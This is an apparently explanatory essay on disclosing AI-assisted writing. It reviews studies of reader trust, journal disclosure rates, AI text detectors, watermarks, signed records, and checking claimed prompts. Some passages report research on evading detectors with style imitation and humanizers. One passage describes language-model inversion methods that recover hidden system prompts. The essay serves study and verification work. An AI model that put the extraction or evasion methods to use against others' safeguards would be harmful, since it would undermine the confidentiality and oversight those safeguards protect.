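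Writers may lose trust by disclosing that they used AI, and may gain some by hiding it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had British adults write paragraphs about political issues and then gave them AI versions to edit. Other people read the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. They thought the AI-assisted writers were more confident and better educated, and in a game with 20 pence at stake, they trusted those writers with 1.56 pence more on average.

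The same experiments help explain the false claims of editing on the EA Forum. Röttger and colleagues told writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed only 23 percent of the paragraphs, usually slightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. So someone who posts generated text and says "I edited and endorse this" may sincerely endorse it but exaggerate how much they edited it.

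Some writers don't mention using AI because they see nothing to disclose. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) finds that readers are more likely than writers to consider disclosure necessary. They disagree most about unplanned use, where readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. A writer who accepts a suggested rewrite without much thought may consider it too trivial to mention, but that lack of thought may be what worries readers.

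### How labels affect readers

Labeling a text as AI-generated makes readers a little more doubtful of it but hardly changes how much it persuades them. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed an article about universal basic income to a random sample of 3,861 British adults. For about half, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 percent of the range. It also reduced interest in the policy, but support stayed about the same.

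Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested arguments for four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. All 1,601 American participants read a message written by GPT-4o. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. However, "expert AI model" is a flattering label, and few people had firm views on the policies.

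*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a newer experiment, in which conversations with a chatbot increased support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. The chatbot was less persuasive when the researchers disclosed that it was meant to persuade people.

That result supports showing prompts, at least indirectly. A label on the newsletter's paragraph about a driving charge would tell readers that AI wrote it. The invented prompt, which begins "Write a short paragraph to persuade our council", would also tell them that it was meant to persuade. But readers of an article might react differently from people talking to a chatbot, and they would have to notice the instruction in the prompt themselves.

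A label can also make readers doubt true information. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use significantly lowered the credibility of correct science texts. The label would be useful if it led readers to check such texts, but disbelief alone would do harm.

### Longer accounts of AI use

Few experiments, if any, show readers the actual prompt. The nearest evidence is *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), which compared a one-line notice on news articles with a paragraph describing the stages at which AI had helped. The paragraph also gave an address for reporting errors and said that a person had reviewed the article, but it didn't include the prompt.

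Forty people took part, but the analysis excludes six who hadn't noticed or read a notice. The other 34 all read four articles with no notice. In two further sessions, 16 of them saw one-line notices and 18 saw detailed ones.

| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Share of articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
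| Willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust was lower only for lifestyle articles; for political articles, it was about the same in all three conditions. The 28 percent in the subscription figures represents only ten "yes" answers out of 36, and the overall difference from no notice narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the session without notices always came first, some of the changes may also be due to boredom or practice.

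Even so, 22 of the 34 said they preferred the detailed notice. Of the 11 who preferred the one-line notice, eight suggested a short notice that readers could expand. That format would suit a prompt well, since only curious readers would need to open it. The increase in source checking is also encouraging, although people said they checked mainly because the topic interested them.

Readers still judge writers more harshly when a disclosure gives a precise amount of AI use. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 readers saw an author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable after learning what percentage of the text AI had written. One thought a writer who had used AI for 40 percent of a persuasive text seemed lazy. A percentage can't show readers how long the writer spent on the other 60 percent, though a transcript might.

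### Disclosure in journals

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compares what authors disclose with how much they seem to use AI. About 70 percent of the 5,114 leading journals in the study had a policy on AI, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. The share of AI-style text grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023 with searchable full text, only 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed AI help with writing.

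Disclosure has become more common, reaching 0.43 percent of papers in the first quarter of 2025. But He and Bu estimated that the share of AI text was then about 40 times as high, which is roughly 17 percent.

The ratio doesn't mean that 39 in 40 authors broke a rule. He and Bu estimate AI use from word patterns across large groups of papers, and their method can't distinguish a generated paragraph from corrected grammar, which some journals let authors leave undeclared. They also looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but some journals want them in a separate section or the cover letter. Even if the ratio were ten times too high, there would still be four papers' worth of AI use for every disclosure.

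A detector can also miss AI use that authors disclose. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) examined papers in *JAMA Network Open* and found that few disclosed AI use, despite the journal's policy. The detector flagged only 40 percent of those that did. The other papers may have contained too little AI-generated text to reach the study's threshold of 10 percent.

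### What a detector's verdict is worth

A detector makes a false positive when it flags a human text as generated. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Emi (2025) puts the overall rate for the detector Pangram at about 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000. Emi works on Pangram, and the figure comes from the company's own tests. The rate ranges from 0.004 percent for academic essays to 0.23 percent for recipes. Pangram works best on texts of more than a couple of hundred words in complete sentences, and the company advises against using it on single sentences, bullet-point outlines or instruction manuals.

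The meaning of a flag also depends on how common generated texts are. If π is the share of texts that AI wrote, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

P(AI | flag) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 forum posts and the detector catches 97 of them. With a false positive rate of one in 10,000, it will also flag about one of the 9,900 human posts, so 99 percent of its flags will be correct. If the texts were recipes, it would flag about 23 human ones, and only 81 percent of its flags would be correct. In a collection of a million texts with only 100 generated ones, about half of all flags would be wrong even at the lower false positive rate. If a publisher scanned a large archive from before 2020, almost all the flags would be false positives.

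Independent tests of Pangram have been favorable. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and matching passages from four models. Pangram flagged none of the human passages from novels or résumés, and its highest false-positive rate was 0.75 percent, for restaurant reviews. An open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human passages, depending on the genre. Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the cutoff that worked best on these same passages, which probably makes all the results somewhat better than they would be in ordinary use.

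The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 at their default settings. Neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any of 495 human passages. That is a good result, but far too small a test to confirm a rate of one in 10,000. If a detector makes no mistakes on n texts, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is about

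3/n = 3/495 ≈ 0.6%.

At that rate, a flag in the forum example would be right only 62 percent of the time. To support Pangram's figure, an independent tester would need to check about 30,000 human texts without a false positive. The company now reports a lower rate for Pangram 4, about one in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

Older detectors were much worse, and their reputation has lasted. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-generated. After AI revised the essays, they flagged only 11.6 percent.

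### Partial use and disguise

The EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label is probably less reliable than "~Entirely AI Written". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on college application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but they produced many more false positives when "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI use.

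AI detectors can flag human-written text after light AI editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) covers research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The detectors flagged none of the originals, but after AI had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. A researcher who wrote an abstract and asked a model to polish it might get the same verdict as one who had the model write it. Pangram says its newer version can tell these cases apart.

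One way to avoid detection is to give the model samples of writing to imitate. In Epoch AI's test, researchers gave models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10 percent of these imitations and GPTZero missed 11 percent, although both had missed almost nothing when the models were given a simple prompt. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 48 percent of the scientific passages that Gemini wrote this way. The technique is not unusual. Boudry also gave Claude samples of his style, presumably to get better prose rather than to hide anything.

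Other writers use "humanizers", programs that rewrite generated text to make it look human. Evidence on whether these fool detectors is mixed. Jabarian and Imas found in BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that Pangram withstood a humanizer called StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed around half of the disguised passages or more. But in the study of research abstracts, another humanizer, Undetectable AI, reduced Pangram's average score to between 0.03 and 0.04 out of 1. Pangram claims that its latest model catches 98.83 percent of texts from 13 common humanizers. Whether a detector catches disguised text seems to depend on the versions of both programs, and a writer can try several humanizers before publishing.

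Detectors will therefore mostly catch people who don't try to hide anything. That may be good enough for the EA Forum, since its main problem was low-effort posts. A campaign with a budget could get past the same scan.

Even when a detector correctly identifies whether a person or an AI wrote the prose, it leaves out much of what readers want to know, including where the ideas came from. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 correctly classified human prose as human 96 percent of the time when the ideas in it came from AI. Someone who copies a model's whole argument in their own words will therefore usually get no AI label. The study didn't score Pangram on the reverse case, human ideas in AI prose, which includes dictated posts like Neel Nanda's.

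### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the model's software puts into the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple version in 2023. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide all tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, then slightly raises the scores of the green ones. In the earlier "The shops lost" example, adding one point to the score of "some" would raise its probability from 24.5 to 46.8 percent. Readers wouldn't notice, because "some" was already a natural choice.

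Someone with the key can count the green tokens. Human text should contain about half, so if g of n tokens are green, the test is

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4).

If 260 of 400 tokens are green, z is 6, and only about one human text in a billion would score that high by chance.

The watermark survives copying and pasting because it consists of the words themselves, but a short quotation is harder to test. With the same share of green tokens, a passage of 100 tokens has a z of only 3, which about one human text in 740 would reach. Paraphrasing makes detection harder still, because only about half the new words are on the green list, and they also change the lists for the words that follow. If a paraphrase removed 70 percent of the excess, the 400-token text would have 218 green tokens and a z of 1.8. About 4 percent of human texts would score at least that high, so the result would be useless as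 evidence against a particular writer.

Google's system for Gemini, SynthID-Text, favors certain tokens in a different way but also relies on a statistical test. The test can indicate that Gemini produced a text, but a negative result doesn't rule out another company's model. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the watermark out. A watermark also survives small edits that change the meaning. If someone added "not" to a watermarked sentence, the text would still test as Gemini's, even though Gemini wrote the opposite.

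### Signed records

A company could also attach a digital signature to a text. Its software would compute a short code from the exact wording and sign the code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the company had signed that wording. Prajod and colleagues mention a voluntary industry standard for such metadata from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

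Signatures are much more precise than watermarks but easier to lose. If the newsletter changed "little trade" to "some trade", the signature would no longer match. If Hart copied the paragraph into an email, the metadata probably wouldn't be copied with it. A missing signature proves nothing, but a valid one is strong evidence if the company is honest and keeps its key safe.

The signature could also cover the prompt, the model version, the settings and the time. This would be the best available evidence that a particular prompt produced a particular text. The signature would also have to cover stored instructions and earlier turns of the conversation, or a writer could put a one-sided request in those and publish a neutral final prompt. It still wouldn't show how many other signed drafts the writer had thrown away.

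*The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) presents an editor that stores a writer's prompts and highlights the model's influence on the text. The paper leaves "non-repudiation", meaning records that nobody can later deny or alter, to future work. Without such records, a dishonest writer could edit the stored prompts before publishing them.

The same is true of a transcript saved as a PDF, which is one drawback of WUR's advice to prefer a saved copy to a link. A link to a conversation on the company's own website is harder to fake, but the account holder can delete it, so a careful writer could provide both.

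### Calculating how likely the text was

If readers have the claimed prompt and access to the model's probabilities, they can test the claim without generating anything. They feed the model the prompt and the published text, and at each point record the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. For a prompt P and a text of n tokens, the total surprise in bits is

S = −Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | P, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

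The 1,000-token essay from the section on reproduction has an expected surprise of 500 bits. If the surprise of each token typically varies by about one bit, independently of the others, the total should usually fall within about 32 bits of 500. A total of 800 would be strong evidence that something in the record was wrong. But a word that a person inserts by hand might easily add ten bits, so 30 such words could account for the difference. The test can therefore disprove the claim "I published this exactly as the model wrote it" much more easily than the claim "I used this prompt".

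Comparing two prompts is more informative. If the newsletter's paragraph is six bits less surprising under the one-sided prompt than under the neutral one, the one-sided prompt was 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to produce it. A reader who started with 4-to-1 odds that Hart had used the neutral prompt, as she said, would now put the odds at 4 to 64, or about a 6 percent chance that she was honest.

A low surprise doesn't prove that the prompt is genuine. A writer could look at the finished text and invent a prompt that asked for each of its points in order, which would make the text less surprising than the real prompt did. But writers have little reason to invent such a prompt, because it would make them look more controlling. Someone who wants to seem impartial would rather publish a short, neutral request. A slanted text tends to be more surprising under a request like that, so the calculation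 is best at detecting the false prompts that writers have most reason to publish.

Some settings allow an even stricter test. Basbøll's top P of 0.9 prevented GPT-3 from producing the least likely tokens, so any such tokens in the text must have come from him. OpenAI has since retired the model, so nobody outside the company can run this test.

For an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can do these calculations. Companies generally don't let the public compute such probabilities for their leading closed models, and readers would need the full system prompt as well. Reasoning adds another obstacle. If the model reasons before it writes, the probability of the text is a sum over every line of reasoning R it might have followed:

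p(T | P) = Σ_R p(R | P) p(T | P, R).

There are far too many possibilities to add up, so even the company could only estimate the total from a sample. Searching its logs for the conversation would work better. Courts can order such a search, as OpenAI's dispute with publishers showed, but an ordinary reader who doubts a newsletter can't.

### Working backwards to the prompt

If a writer publishes no prompt at all, a reader can ask a model to guess it from the text. By Bayes' rule,

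P(prompt | text) ∝ P(text | prompt) × P(prompt).

When several prompts would be about equally likely to produce a text, a guess about which one was used depends mostly on which prompts people usually write. Anyone could guess from the newsletter's paragraph that the request was for a short paragraph in favor of a driving charge. But the paragraph contains little evidence of whether the request included the words "leave out any where it failed".

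Researchers have recovered prompts much more exactly when they had more data than a single published text. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), John Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities that a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model, gave to every possible next token. The trained model got 27 percent of the prompts exactly right. Those probabilities contain far more information than one published word, and readers of an essay never see them. A later method by Collin Zhang, Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov needs only ordinary outputs, but it uses many outputs from the same prompt. It is therefore a greater threat to a company with a secret system prompt, if anyone can query its model repeatedly, than to an essayist who publishes one text.

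Newer models may well be better at guessing a prompt from its output, but no model can recover an instruction that left no trace in the text, such as a request to include failures when the generating model found none.

### What can be checked today

The table shows how far a reader can get with each kind of claim, and what stronger evidence would look like.

| Claim | What a reader can check alone | Stronger evidence |
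|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of this text | Usually, with a good detector, if the text is long and nobody has disguised it | A watermark or the company's logs |
| A person wrote this text | Less reliably, because imitation and humanizers can fool a detector | Dated drafts, or a witness |
| The writer edited it substantially | Not from the finished text | A first draft that someone else kept |
| This model wrote it | Seldom with confidence | A watermark, signature or the company's logs |
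| This prompt produced it | Only whether the prompt could plausibly have done so, by running it | A signed record or the company's logs |

Joan Hart's invented disclosure would be hard to check by any of these methods. Her paragraph has fewer than 30 words, too few for a detector to judge reliably. A reader could run her prompt, but couldn't confirm that she ran it only twice or that the memory feature was off. But the reader could look up the *Marsh End Gazette* article that Hart cites to explain why she cut a sentence. If it doesn't report that most of the shops had announced their closure before the charge began, her reason is false.
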